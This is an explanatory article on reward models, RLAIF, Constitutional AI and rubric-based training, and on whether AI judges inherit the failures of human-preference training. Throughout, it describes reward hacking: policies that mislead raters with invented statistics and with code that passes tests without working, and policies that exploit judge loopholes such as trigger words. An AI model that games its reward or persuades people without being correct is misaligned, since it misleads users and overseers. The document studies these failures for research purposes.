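# Whether AI Feedback and Constitution-Based Training Inherit the Failures of Human-Preference Reward Models

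## How human-preference reward models work and how they fail

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models to give answers that people prefer. Developers use it when nobody can write down a formula for a good answer but people can say which of two answers is better. They fit a second model, the reward model, to many such comparisons and then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The method became widely known with the release of ChatGPT in 2022. It also produced models that padded their answers, flattered their users and sounded more confident than they should have.

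Since then developers have handed much of the raters' job to other language models. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), an AI judge compares or scores the answers, often using a written standard: a constitution of general principles, a developer's detailed specification, or a rubric of criteria for a single prompt. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) points out that RLAIF keeps the mathematical structure of RLHF and replaces the human raters with AI judges. Some of RLHF's failures are therefore likely to carry over. It is less clear which ones do, how, and how badly, and the answer depends on the details of how RLHF works.

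### From comparisons to a score

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) divides the process into three steps: train a language model to follow instructions, collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, and optimize the language model, called the policy, against that reward model.

In the second step, language models write two or more answers to a prompt and a person picks the better one. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in a statistical survey also titled *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give a real example. Asked who the South African president was, one model answered Jacob Zuma. Another answered Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions can change and that the user should check recent sources. The rater preferred the second answer. The comparison data include the prompt, the preferred answer and the rejected answer, but not the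 rater's reason, which may have been the correct name, the caveat or the extra length.

The reward model turns such records into one number, r, for each answer. It is usually a language model whose last layer developers have replaced with one that outputs a single score. The Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons, connects the scores to the choices:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

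Suppose the reward model gives the Ramaphosa answer 2.0 and the Zuma answer 0.5. From the difference of 1.5, the formula predicts that a rater will choose Ramaphosa with probability 0.82. Training minimizes the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the rater's choice. If the rater chose Ramaphosa, the loss is −ln 0.82, about 0.20, and the scores barely move. Had the rater chosen Zuma, the loss would have been −ln 0.18, about 1.70, and the update would have pushed the two scores together much harder.

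Any two scores 1.5 apart, such as 12.0 and 10.5, give the same 0.82 probability that raters prefer the higher-scored answer. Because only differences matter, the scores rank answers to a prompt but don't measure whether any of them is good. They also reflect whatever sways raters. If raters pick the longer of two otherwise equal answers 60% of the time, the best-fitting score gap is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, in favor of the longer answer, even though nobody chose to reward length.

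### Training against the score

In the last step the policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers usually subtract a penalty, so that the policy maximizes

average reward − β × KL(policy ‖ starting model)

The KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved from the model it started as. It is the average, over answers the policy writes, of the logarithm of the ratio of the policy's probability for the answer to the starting model's. If the starting model would have given an answer with probability 0.001 and the policy now gives it with probability 0.02, the log ratio is ln 20, about 3.0, and with β at 0.1 the penalty subtracts 0.3 points from the reward. The penalty keeps the policy close to the kind of text on which the reward model's scores are informative, but it doesn't correct errors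 in those scores. The policy can still learn to pad its answers if a little padding raises the score more than it raises the penalty.

Early RLHF mostly used an algorithm called PPO, which trains an additional network to predict how much reward to expect. Many recent experiments with AI judges use group relative policy optimization (GRPO) instead, which needs no such network. The policy writes several answers to the same prompt, the judge scores each, and each answer receives an advantage:

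advantage = (its reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If a judge scores eight answers 1 or 0 and accepts only one, the mean score is 0.125 and the sample standard deviation is 0.35, so the accepted answer gets an advantage of about +2.5 and each of the rest gets about −0.35. If it accepts six, each accepted answer gets about +0.54. If it accepts all eight or none, every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes nothing to training.

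This arithmetic gives a large advantage to a rare success on a hard prompt, which is often what developers want. It gives an equally large advantage to a rare worthless answer that the judge accepts by mistake. Where honest attempts mostly fail, such an answer may be the only accepted one in its group. Lambert describes a variant, Dr. GRPO, that drops the division by the standard deviation, but the model then learns less from prompts that only one answer gets right.

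### What went wrong with human raters

Training raises a proxy reward, a score that stands in for the quality developers want. To find out whether quality improves too, researchers need a reference measure that plays no part in training, such as an answer key, a panel of unhurried experts or a stronger judge. Reward hacking means raising the proxy reward by exploiting its errors instead of doing the task better. Lambert distinguishes this from ordinary overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples and badly on new ones. A policy that hacks its reward also scores higher on new prompts, so testing it on new prompts with the same reward model will not expose the problem.

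AI feedback and constitution-based training may inherit four failures of RLHF. The first is overoptimization, the stage of training at which the proxy reward still rises while the reference measure stalls or falls. The second is reward for surface features. Length, formatting and a confident tone often accompany the answers that raters choose, so the reward model comes to reward them directly. The third is sycophancy, which is agreeing with or praising the user when correction or qualification is called for. The fourth is persuasion without correctness, in which the policy gets better at convincing raters that it is right without being right more often.

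*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measures the last of these with real people. On QuALITY, a reading test with passages of about 5,000 tokens (word fragments), the policy chose between two answers and argued for its choice. On APPS, a set of programming problems, it wrote Python code. The researchers trained with PPO against three proxies. Two were reward models for the reading task, one fitted to human verdicts on such arguments and the other to general preferences from the public comparison site Chatbot Arena. For programming, where they lacked enough human data, they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests for the problem. This imitated the raters, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot.

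Then 35 evaluators hired online had three minutes to judge each reading answer, and 10 students had ten minutes for each program. They earned more for correct verdicts and did not know which model had written what. Correctness barely changed after RLHF. The raters' verdicts changed a good deal:

| Setting | Change in rater approval | Raters' error rate, before → after | Wrong answers that raters accepted, before → after |
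|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The trained reading model produced made-up statistics and quotations that raters found convincing. The programming model produced tangled, incorrect code that still passed every test the raters tried. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the models gave more correct answers, and their wrong answers fooled people far less often.

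Researchers have often cited this result as a natural example of misaligned training, but *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* casts serious doubt on it. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the training setup cut the reading passages so short that 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models never saw the passage. Because the policy usually couldn't find the right answer and the reward models couldn't check it, training could improve little except the policy's rhetoric.

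Chandna and colleagues reran the setting with the general reward model. They gave the full passage to both the policy and the reward model, switched to a newer policy (Llama 3.1), and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, compared with about 50% in the original, and the hacking disappeared. Their further claim that the missing information was the entire cause is harder to accept, because the hacking did not return when they withheld that information again and kept the newer policy. Accuracy in that run hardly rose above chance. They also counted a run as hacking only if accuracy fell, whereas Wen and colleagues had mainly reported that it failed to rise. They did not repeat the human study or rerun the other two settings, though they found that the setup had also truncated about a third of the programming prompts.

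The original team replied in a forum version of the critique, *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?*. They defend truncation as common practice and the hidden passage as realistic, since a rater with three minutes cannot check a long text either. This fairly describes some supervision, but the published paper presented the setup as standard RLHF, and the percentages in the table are a poor guide to what a well-built pipeline would produce. The study still supports the conditional result that training rewards persuasion when the scorer cannot check what it scores. AI judges often work under that condition because developers use them where no answer key exists.

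### Three routes to the same symptom

When a policy trained with an AI judge shows one of these failures, the cause may be the optimization, the judge's own training, or a weakness specific to AI judges. Identifying the cause matters because each one requires a different remedy.

An optimization failure is one that any imperfect score produces under enough pressure, whether the score comes from humans or an AI. The evidence for it is a failure that appears with both human-trained reward models and AI judges and grows as training goes on. Such evidence needs a control, because accuracy can also stall when the model is too small or the run is too short. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained two small policies on grade-school math against AI judges that saw no reference answers, then repeated the training with true correctness as the reward. Under the judges, acceptance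 rose but accuracy on new problems did not detectably improve. Under the true reward, the larger policy gained 5.4 percentage points, so its lack of improvement under the judges was due to the judges' scoring. The smaller policy showed no detectable gain even with the true reward, so its flat accuracy is not evidence of a problem with the judges.

A passed-down bias is one that the judge acquired in its own training and that the policy then learns from the judge. A full demonstration has to show both steps. Researchers can show the first by comparing a judge before and after its own preference training, or by comparing judges with different training histories. To show the second, they have to change the judge's verdicts, hold everything else fixed, and see whether the policy's behavior changes to match.

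Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, did this for the second link. They trained models to answer factual questions or say "I don't know", with half a point for abstaining. Twelve of the 750 training questions were about capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia, that the model already answered correctly. When the researchers switched the grader's verdicts on those 12 from accept to reject, the trained Llama model's refusal rate on other former-state capitals, all unseen in training, rose from 5% to 90%. Models trained by a strict AI judge also stopped answering questions in this category, but they still knew most of the answers. With the words "I don't know" blocked, they got 94% of the refused capitals right.

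Errors without a pattern behaved differently. Yue and Vance built a grader that accepted an arbitrary 35% of wrong answers. After they trained a policy against it, the grader accepted 83–85% of the policy's wrong answers to the training questions, but only 35–36% of its wrong answers to new questions, the rate expected by chance. A bias seems to carry over to new questions when the policy can recognize the kind of question or the form of answer it affects. Their experiment does not establish the source of the judges' bias against former states.

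The third route is a judge-specific flaw, an exploitable error that AI judges make and human raters generally do not. For instance, some judges mark a response as correct although it contains no solution. To establish such a flaw, researchers have to show the same responses to people, because a hurried person might make the same mistake. Wang gives a borderline case in which the AI judge accepted a neatly worked solution, as many tired teachers would, although the last line adds 5, 8 and 28 and gets 31 after every earlier step is right.

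The routes can combine in a single run. A judge may have learned a mild bias toward long answers from human preference data, and heavy optimization may then amplify it into pages of padding. Swapping the scorer can help separate the causes. A failure that persists under every imperfect scorer points to optimization, one that appears only with judges that share a particular training history points to inheritance, and one that disappears when people do the scoring points to a flaw in AI judges.

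### Why a biased judge does not prove a biased policy

Much of the evidence against AI judges comes from static tests, in which researchers count a judge's errors on a fixed set of answers. Experience with ordinary reward models suggests that such tests don't reliably predict what training will do. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) cites several findings that more accurate reward models do not necessarily yield better policies. *RewardBench 2* (2025), which introduced a benchmark of reward-model accuracy, reports that its scores are a strong guide for best-of-N sampling, where a system writes several answers and keeps the top-scoring one, but that good scores are necessary and not sufficient for success in RLHF.

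*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models the judge's score as the sum of true quality, a bias term, and noise, and defines reward hacking as growth of the average bias term during training. A static test can establish that the bias term exists, but whether it grows also depends on the policy.

*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) quantifies the policy's role. GRPO can reinforce a loophole only if the policy produces it and the judge accepts it. The paper therefore defines a worthless pattern's exposure as the expected number of times it is rewarded per training step, calculated by multiplying the number of answers per step by the share in which the starting policy produces the pattern and the rate at which the judge accepts it. With 256 answers per step, a pattern that makes up 0.3% of answers and is accepted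 90% of the time earns about 0.7 rewards per step, while one that makes up 4% of answers and is accepted 60% of the time earns about 6. Twelve of the 36 main runs ended in exploitation. The pattern with the highest exposure came first in all 12, while the pattern that the judge accepted most often came first in only 6.

Accuracy was an even worse guide to whether a judge would be exploited. Of two related judges, the one that was more accurate on ordinary answers (0.979 against 0.933) was exploited in all three of its runs on hard problems, while the less accurate one was exploited in one run. All the exploitation occurred on hard problems, which is consistent with how GRPO calculates advantage, since an accepted exploit had about 2.6 times as much advantage on hard problems as on easy ones.

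Lyu and colleagues had to plant the patterns to get these results. Without planting, their policy produced one of them in only 19 of 174,760 responses, and no exploitation appeared within 300 steps. So a judge can have a glaring flaw that a given policy never exploits. It is unclear how reassuring this is, since the policy was small, the runs were short and the tasks were all mathematics. Exposure also predicts only which loophole the policy exploits first, and in several runs a pattern that the judge accepted more readily took over later.

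A shortcut can also first appear during training. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) introduced a pattern in the position of the rewarded answer among multiple-choice options. The resulting habit of choosing option A emerged during optimization rather than simply reflecting a bias of the base models, and it carried over to tests with shuffled options. Some models developed the habit quickly and others much less, so a result for one pairing of policy and scorer may not hold for another.

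## How AI judgments and written principles become a reward

An AI judge's assessment of an answer changes the policy through several steps. In the longest version, a prompt turns a written principle into a question, the judge answers with a probability, a second model learns to predict that probability, and reinforcement learning trains the policy to produce answers with higher predicted probabilities. Each step can add errors, and some also reduce earlier errors.

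### Constitutional AI

Constitution-based training takes its name from a method developed at the AI company Anthropic. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) tried to make an assistant harmless without human labels of harm. They started with a model that had been trained with RLHF to be helpful and would help with almost anything. They wrote 16 principles about harm, which they chose fairly informally.

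The method starts with critique and revision. The helpful model answers a prompt designed to draw out a harmful response. In the paper's example, a user wants to get into a neighbor's wifi and the model recommends an app. The researchers then add an instruction, picked at random from the constitution, to identify what is harmful in the answer. The model writes that getting into the wifi would invade the neighbor's privacy and may be illegal. The researchers add a matching instruction to rewrite the answer, and the model now advises against the idea. Bai and colleagues ran four rounds of critique and revision on each of 182,831 prompts. People had written about 42,500 of the prompts, and a language model had written the rest.

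The critiques were often inaccurate or overstated. The rewrites were usually less harmful anyway, and including the critique step made little difference for large models. So a critique that reads well is weak evidence about why the revision improved.

Next, the researchers used supervised training to fine-tune a pretrained model on the revisions, mixed with ordinary answers from the helpful model to keep the new one useful. Both kinds of text came from a model trained with RLHF, so the new model could pick up that model's stylistic habits before any judge scored an answer.

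The tuned model then writes two answers to each harmful prompt, and an AI judge receives the conversation, one randomly chosen principle, and the answers labeled A and B. One principle is to choose the answer that is less harmful and closer to what "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would say. The researchers rescale the probabilities that the judge gives to the letters A and B so that they add up to one. If the judge gives A 0.45 and B 0.15, the label is 0.75 for A and 0.25 for B. These soft labels worked much better than rounding each label to 1 or 0, probably because the judge's probabilities matched its accuracy fairly well.

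When Bai and colleagues had the judge reason in writing before choosing, the reasoning usually ended by naming a winner. This pushed the judge's probability for each answer close to 0 or 1, and policies trained on such labels gave more extreme responses. The researchers therefore clamped the probabilities to between 40% and 60%. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a label of 0.99 corresponds to a score gap of ln 99, about 4.6, while a clamped label of 0.60 corresponds to a gap of only 0.41. Clamping therefore shrinks the gap by a factor of about eleven, whether the confident verdict is right or wrong. It never changes which answer wins, so if the judge reliably prefers the wrong kind of answer, the reward model still learns to prefer it.

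A preference model, which is Anthropic's term for a reward model, then learns from the labels, and reinforcement learning proceeds as in RLHF. The preference model sees prompts and answers but not the principles. It learns how the judge applied 16 principles on average, and the constitution ends up as a single unexplained number. (Deliberative alignment, a later method, teaches the policy the written rules themselves.)

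The preference model learned from 182,831 AI comparisons about harmlessness and 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness. If the human raters preferred long or flattering answers, their labels could pass that preference directly into the reward. The basic version used a pretrained model as the judge, while the reasoning version used the helpful RLHF model, so only the reasoning version could pass on biases from preference training through the judge's verdicts.

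Crowdworkers found the resulting policy less harmful, at a given level of helpfulness, than one trained on human labels for both qualities. It was also almost never evasive. Anthropic's earlier RLHF model had often evaded sensitive questions because raters had rewarded evasion, so AI feedback removed a fault that human feedback had created. But the comparison somewhat favored the constitutional policy, because Bai and colleagues told the crowdworkers in the final test to prefer an explained refusal to an evasive one, and the RLHF model had learned from labels collected before that instruction existed. Fresh human labels under the new instruction might have closed part of the gap. Training the constitutional policy for too long also made it harsh and formulaic.

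### Replacing the labels and nothing else

In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) at Google came close to isolating the effect of replacing human labels with AI ones. They took existing sets of human comparisons, had the large version of Google's PaLM 2 model label the same pairs, trained one reward model on each set of labels, and optimized a policy against each reward model. The policies came from the smallest version of PaLM 2. The tasks were summarizing Reddit posts, helpful dialogue and harmless dialogue.

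Their judge had a position bias, a tendency to favor a summary because of where it appears. When the researchers swapped the order of two summaries, the large model still chose the same position 18% of the time, and the smallest did so 56% of the time. So they asked the judge about every pair in both orders and averaged the results. If the judge gives summary A an 80% chance of being better when A comes first and a 30% chance when it comes second, the average is 55%, a near tie. Averaging offsets position bias because each summary appears once in each position. It doesn't correct a preference for long summaries, because swapping the order doesn't change which one is longer.

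Human evaluators then ranked the policies' outputs, or for harmless dialogue rated each answer separately. The last column estimates what the result would have been with answers of equal length:

| Human evaluation | As measured | Length-corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries: RLAIF preferred to starting model | 71% | 59% |
| Summaries: RLHF preferred to starting model | 73% | 61% |
| Summaries: RLAIF preferred to RLHF | 50% | 47% |
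| Helpful dialogue: RLAIF preferred to starting model | 63% | 61% |
| Helpful dialogue: RLHF preferred to starting model | 64% | 61% |
| Helpful dialogue: RLAIF preferred to RLHF | 52% | 50% |
| Harmless dialogue: starting model's answers rated harmless | 64% | 64% |
| Harmless dialogue: RLHF answers rated harmless | 76% | 78% |
| Harmless dialogue: RLAIF answers rated harmless | 88% | 91% |

Neither uncorrected head-to-head result differed significantly from an even split, but RLAIF's lead on harmlessness was significant. RLAIF achieved these results even though reward models trained on AI labels predicted human preferences less accurately than those trained on human labels. For summaries, the human-trained reward model picked the one people preferred 79.3% of the time, compared with 74.2% for the AI-trained model. For helpful dialogue, the figures were 76.0% and 67.8%.

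Lee and colleagues also tried a judge no larger than the policy, the smallest PaLM 2. It agreed with human preferences on only 62.7% of summary pairs, compared with 78.0% for the large judge. Evaluators still preferred the resulting policy to the starting model 68% of the time. After correction for length, the figure was 59%, the same as with the large judge. Evidently, a reward model fitted to many thousands of labels can average out many scattered errors. The 78% figure overstates how well the large judge compares with human raters, who agreed with each other 73–77% of the time, because Lee and colleagues tested the judge only on pairs where the human rater was highly confident.

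### What equal win rates can hide

The ties show that human raters liked the two policies' outputs about equally. This is useful to anyone deciding whether to pay for human labels, since Lee and colleagues estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much. The ties are much weaker evidence about whether AI feedback inherits RLHF's failures, because two policies that share a failure can also tie.

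The length correction is an example. RLAIF summaries averaged 164 characters and RLHF summaries 161, against 132 for the starting model. When the researchers adjusted for length, each policy lost more than half of its margin over an even split. Both had gained much of their advantage by writing more, which the head-to-head score of 50% doesn't reflect. The correction could be too large, since some of the extra text may have been useful.

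Different failures can also cancel out. Lee and colleagues noticed that RLHF summaries sometimes invented facts, such as the age of a post's author, where the RLAIF summaries did not. The RLAIF summaries, however, sometimes ran sentences together. A blind ranking of 70 examples found no significant difference between the two, but a sample that small could miss a sizable one.

Summaries from both policies often ended in strings of stray periods or spaces. The researchers suspected reward hacking and used a program to remove these characters before evaluators saw the summaries. They also chose each final policy from four high-scoring checkpoints, using an AI judge's comparisons and their own reading of about a dozen outputs. These steps are sensible ways to get a good policy and a fair test of content, but they make it hard to tell from the final scores how far either policy would have gone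 wrong under longer training.

Rare failures would barely change a policy's win rate. If one of two otherwise equal policies gives a terrible answer 1% of the time and loses every one of those comparisons, its win rate falls from 50% to 49.5%. With 2,000 independent comparisons, the standard error is about 1.1 points, more than twice the drop.

The experiment also cannot show what happens when a judge has itself learned from human preferences, as chat models generally have. Google had trained the PaLM 2 judges to follow instructions but had not used reinforcement learning on them.

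### Scoring answers without a reward model

A reward model is fitted to answers from an early policy, so it becomes outdated as training moves the policy toward answers outside that data. Lee and colleagues avoided this with direct RLAIF, in which the judge scores every answer during training. They prompted the judge to rate each answer from 1 to 10, then averaged the ten possible ratings, weighted by the probability the judge assigned to each. For example, if the judge assigned 50% to 7, 30% to 8 and 20% to 9, the score would be 7.7. They then rescaled the scores to range from −1 to 1.

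With the smallest PaLM 2 model as judge, evaluators preferred summaries from a policy trained directly on the judge's scores 60% of the time, or 56% after correcting for length, over summaries from a policy trained with a reward model fitted to the same judge's judgments. In helpful dialogue, the judge was the same model the policy started from, and the trained policy still won 66% of comparisons against it.

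In direct scoring, the AI judge's rating of each answer is used as the reward. This avoids the errors a separate reward model would make in learning the judge's preferences, but it also means that no reward model smooths out the judge's quirks, and the policy can test new answers on the judge at every step. Because the judge rates one answer at a time, there is no pair whose order can be swapped. The judge must also apply a steady standard across separate ratings, which a comparison between two answers doesn't require.

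### Rubrics

Rubric-based training splits the overall judgment into small questions. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had a language model write 7 to 20 criteria for each prompt, based on a reference answer. Each criterion j has a weight wⱼ, and the judge sets cⱼ to 1 if an answer meets the criterion and to 0 if it does not:

reward = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

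Gunjal and colleagues gave essential criteria a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3, and pitfalls to avoid 0.9. A small rubric with these weights, for a question about treating a minor burn, might look like this:

| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says to cool the burn under running water | 1.0 | 1 | 0 |
| Says when to see a doctor | 0.7 | 0 | 1 |
| Mentions pain relief | 0.3 | 0 | 1 |
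| Avoids recommending ice or butter | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
| Reward | | 1.9/2.9 = 0.66 | 1.9/2.9 = 0.66 |

Answer B omits the one essential step but still ties with answer A, because in a weighted sum, points from other criteria can make up for the missing ones. An empty answer would earn 0.31 for not recommending butter. The formula in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) would also give an empty answer points, because it gives pitfalls negative weights and awards their points to any answer that avoids them.

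The judge can also misapply a criterion. If it accepts "look after the burn promptly" as advice to cool the burn, answer B's reward jumps to 1.0. A mistake about pain relief changes the reward by only 0.10, but GRPO can give small mistakes as much influence as large ones because it divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If seven of eight answers tie and the eighth gets undeserved credit, the eighth answer's advantage is about +2.5, whether that credit was worth 0.3 or 1.0.

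Even when every verdict is right, a criterion's influence on the reward may not match its weight. Some systems score each criterion with the judge's probability that it is met, instead of a 1 or 0. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) points out that the gap between the met and unmet scores then differs from one criterion to another. Suppose the probability rises from 0.05 to 0.95 when an answer meets one criterion, but only from 0.40 to 0.60 when it meets another. If the two have equal weights, meeting the first raises the reward four and a half times as much.

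Gunjal and colleagues also tested having the judge read the whole rubric and give a single rating from 1 to 10. This did better than the weighted sum, but it hides which criterion earned the points. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, a policy trained on ratings made without a rubric or reference answer scored 23.9%. Showing the judge a reference answer raised this to 31.7%, and giving it a rubric derived from that answer raised it to 35.9%. Rubrics written without the reference reached only 32.0%, so much of the benefit came from the expert knowledge in the reference and a smaller part from the rubric format. Training with the physicians' own rubrics gave 34.8%.

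These gains may overstate the improvement, because GPT-4o mini was the judge in both training and the HealthBench evaluation, and a policy that had learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses would also have scored higher. The method also gained up to 7% over plain ratings on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice science test with an answer key, which suggests that part of the improvement was real.

The choice of judge also matters, because even with a fixed rubric, the judge decides what counts as meeting it. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained the same small policy with the same rubrics under five different judges, and the results varied substantially.

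### What a fixed budget buys

Comparing equal numbers of human and AI labels can mislead because AI labels are so much cheaper. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) compared equal spending instead. They estimated that a human comparison cost $1.30, while a synthetic one cost about one cent for helpfulness or two cents for summarization. For helpfulness, $100 therefore bought 76 human examples or nearly 10,000 synthetic ones. They trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters with direct preference optimization, which learns from preference pairs without a separate reward model.

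Synthetic data matched or beat human data at every budget where the researchers tried both, from $100 to $1,000. Most of its benefit came from the first few hundred dollars, after which results leveled off or fell. One model's win rate on helpfulness dropped from 87.6% to 79.4% at $1,000. The best human data for helpfulness became competitive only at $13,000, where it beat the best synthetic result for two of the three models. It never caught up on summarization. Splitting the $13,000 between the two sources generally did worse than spending it all on the better one.

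We would expect the early plateau if additional labels from one judge mostly repeat the information in earlier ones. Banerjee and colleagues offer roughly that explanation, but a single small model also wrote all the synthetic conversations and answers, so the experiment can't separate the effects of that model's limits from those of the judge's. For the same reason, the study compares whole datasets and doesn't isolate the effect of who supplied the labels. Training on one human dataset, which inferred preferences from Reddit votes, made every model less helpful than it was before training.

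The win rates also came from an AI judge, which may favor policies trained on another AI judge's preferences. The researchers checked its judgments against those of two team members on 50 comparisons per task. On helpfulness, it agreed with them 72% and 76% of the time, and they agreed with each other 80% of the time. This is reassuring about gross errors, but it would not reveal a bias the judge and both researchers shared.

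### Noisy people and consistent machines

Lambert gives a rule of thumb for choosing between the two sources: human preference data have high noise and low bias, and AI preference data have low noise and high bias. To see what this means, apply the earlier split of a judge's score to any rater, human or AI:

score = true quality + systematic error + noise

The systematic error is the same every time the rater rates the same prompt and answer, while the noise varies between ratings and averages out to zero.

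Suppose five people judge which of two answers is better, each is right 70% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The majority is right when at least three of them are, which happens with probability 0.309 + 0.360 + 0.168, or about 84%. But an AI judge that always gets the same 10% of cases wrong stays at 90% accuracy no matter how many times it is asked.

The judge in this example is still the better choice for labeling a fixed set of answers, since matching its 90% accuracy would take nine such people. Training is different because the policy determines which answers the judge sees next. If the policy can detect what the misjudged 10% have in common, it can produce more answers of that kind.

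The example also overstates the people's accuracy by assuming that their mistakes are independent. Suppose instead that a shared taste misleads them on a fifth of the cases, so that each person is right only 40% of the time on those and 77.5% of the time on the rest. Each person is still right 70% of the time overall, but a majority vote of five is now right 80% of the time. On the misleading cases, the majority of five is right only 32% of the time, which is worse than one person alone, and a very large panel would get nearly all of them wrong.

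Real raters do share tastes, as Anthropic's crowdworkers did when they rewarded evasive answers. *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators* (2023) found that people comparing answers were swayed by the order of the answers, irrelevant details and statements about what the majority preferred, though less than the 16 now-old language models it tested were on average. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that shared working conditions can push raters' choices in the same direction, and that reward models will probably absorb the shift. If such a condition turns an even split into 55 to 45, the Bradley–Terry score gap moves from zero to 0.20, and collecting more labels under the same conditions makes that estimate more precise without removing the shift.

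Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *From Fallback to Frontline*, put the rule to a direct test in a different kind of task. They break the squared error of an average of k ratings into three parts:

error = bias² + γV + (1 − γ)V/k

V is the variance of a single rating, and γ is the correlation between different raters' errors. Collecting more ratings shrinks only the last term. People and language models then estimated what share of women, men or non-binary people would find an online comment toxic. The true values came from at least 50 members of each group rating the comment for themselves. The language models' estimates had less variance than the people's, as the rule predicts, but they also had less bias. People consistently underestimated how many group members would find a comment toxic, and averaging more people's estimates soon stopped improving accuracy.

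That result counts against any general claim that AI labels are more biased. It doesn't fully apply to judging answers, where the target is quality rather than a group's average opinion. Amin and colleagues also found that letting the models reason first could make their estimates worse, because the models shifted from predicting the group's reaction toward applying a definition of toxicity. That shift might help a judge with a written standard, which is supposed to apply a definition.

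The other half of the rule, that AI labels have little noise, has better support. When Banerjee and colleagues had their AI judge label each pair 32 times in shuffled order, 92% of its votes on helpfulness and 88% on summarization matched its own majority. Lee and colleagues found that averaging several samples of the judge's reasoning reduced its agreement with people, which is consistent with its remaining errors being mostly systematic. Combining different judges does not always fix such errors either. In experiments by Liu, Harrington and colleagues, a simple average of judges did no better than the best single judge, perhaps because the judges shared errors or because the weaker ones made the average less accurate.

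In training, the kind of error can matter more than the amount. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, added errors to a perfect checker of decimal sums. Moderate random errors and wrongly rejecting correct answers in a particular format both slowed learning but hardly changed final performance. Wrongly accepting answers that shared a recognizable pattern did lasting harm. When the checker accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", the policy learned to open with it and stopped improving early. When the word was "python", the policy learned to write code-like text with an invented output, and its accuracy fell almost to zero. The checker's error rate at the start of training did not predict which of these outcomes would occur.

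*Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (2025) studied training in which the policy's own most common answer serves as the answer key. The resulting errors depend on the policy, and they did substantially more damage than independent errors at the same overall rate. Wrongly rewarding answers also did more damage than wrongly rejecting them.

Accuracy is still a rough guide to whether a judge will improve a policy. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of such experiments, cites work in which judges that were at most 81% accurate left a policy worse than it started, while those that were at least 92% accurate improved it. The 90% judge in the example above falls between the two. But a systematic error does little harm if the policy can't exploit it for more reward. In one case the review describes, faulty programming tests inflated the training reward without changing accuracy on new problems,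 and over 800 steps the policy never learned to exploit them further.

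## What happens when an AI judge is optimized against for a long time

A flawed judge can look harmless in a short training run. To see the eventual effects of its errors, researchers have to keep training after the reference measure stops improving. They first did this systematically with reward models, and they still usually compare AI judges against the curves from those experiments.

### The original overoptimization curves

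Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how answer quality changes as optimization against a reward model continues. Collecting enough human ratings to draw smooth curves would have cost too much, so they replaced the human raters with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, which they called the "gold" model. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict its choices. Finally, they optimized against these smaller models and used the gold model's score as the reference measure of quality.

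They tried both best-of-n selection, which picks among n answers from an unchanged policy, and reinforcement learning, which changes the policy itself. Their scale for the amount of optimization was d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. For best-of-n selection, the divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n. Counted from zero at the start, the reference score followed these curves:

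best-of-n selection: d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: d(a − b·ln d)

The constant a sets how fast quality rises at first, and b sets how strongly further optimization counteracts that rise. Larger reward models had a smaller b, so quality peaked higher.

Suppose a is 1 and b is 0.2 for best-of-n selection. The curve peaks at d = 2.5, where its slope, a − 2bd, is zero. The KL divergence there is 6.25, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 1,400 answers, and the reference score is 1.25. The best of 10 answers would score 0.90, and the best of 100 would score 1.18. The best of 60,000, the largest number Gao and colleagues tried, would score 1.16, slightly less than the best of 100.

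The reinforcement learning curve peaks where ln d = a/b − 1. If a = 1 and b = 0.4, the score peaks at 1.79 when d = 4.5 and falls to 1.35 by d = 8. It is also much easier to go far past the peak with reinforcement learning than with sampling. Sampling always starts from the same policy, so each further unit of KL divergence takes nearly three times as many answers, whereas each training step starts from a policy that earlier steps have already moved.

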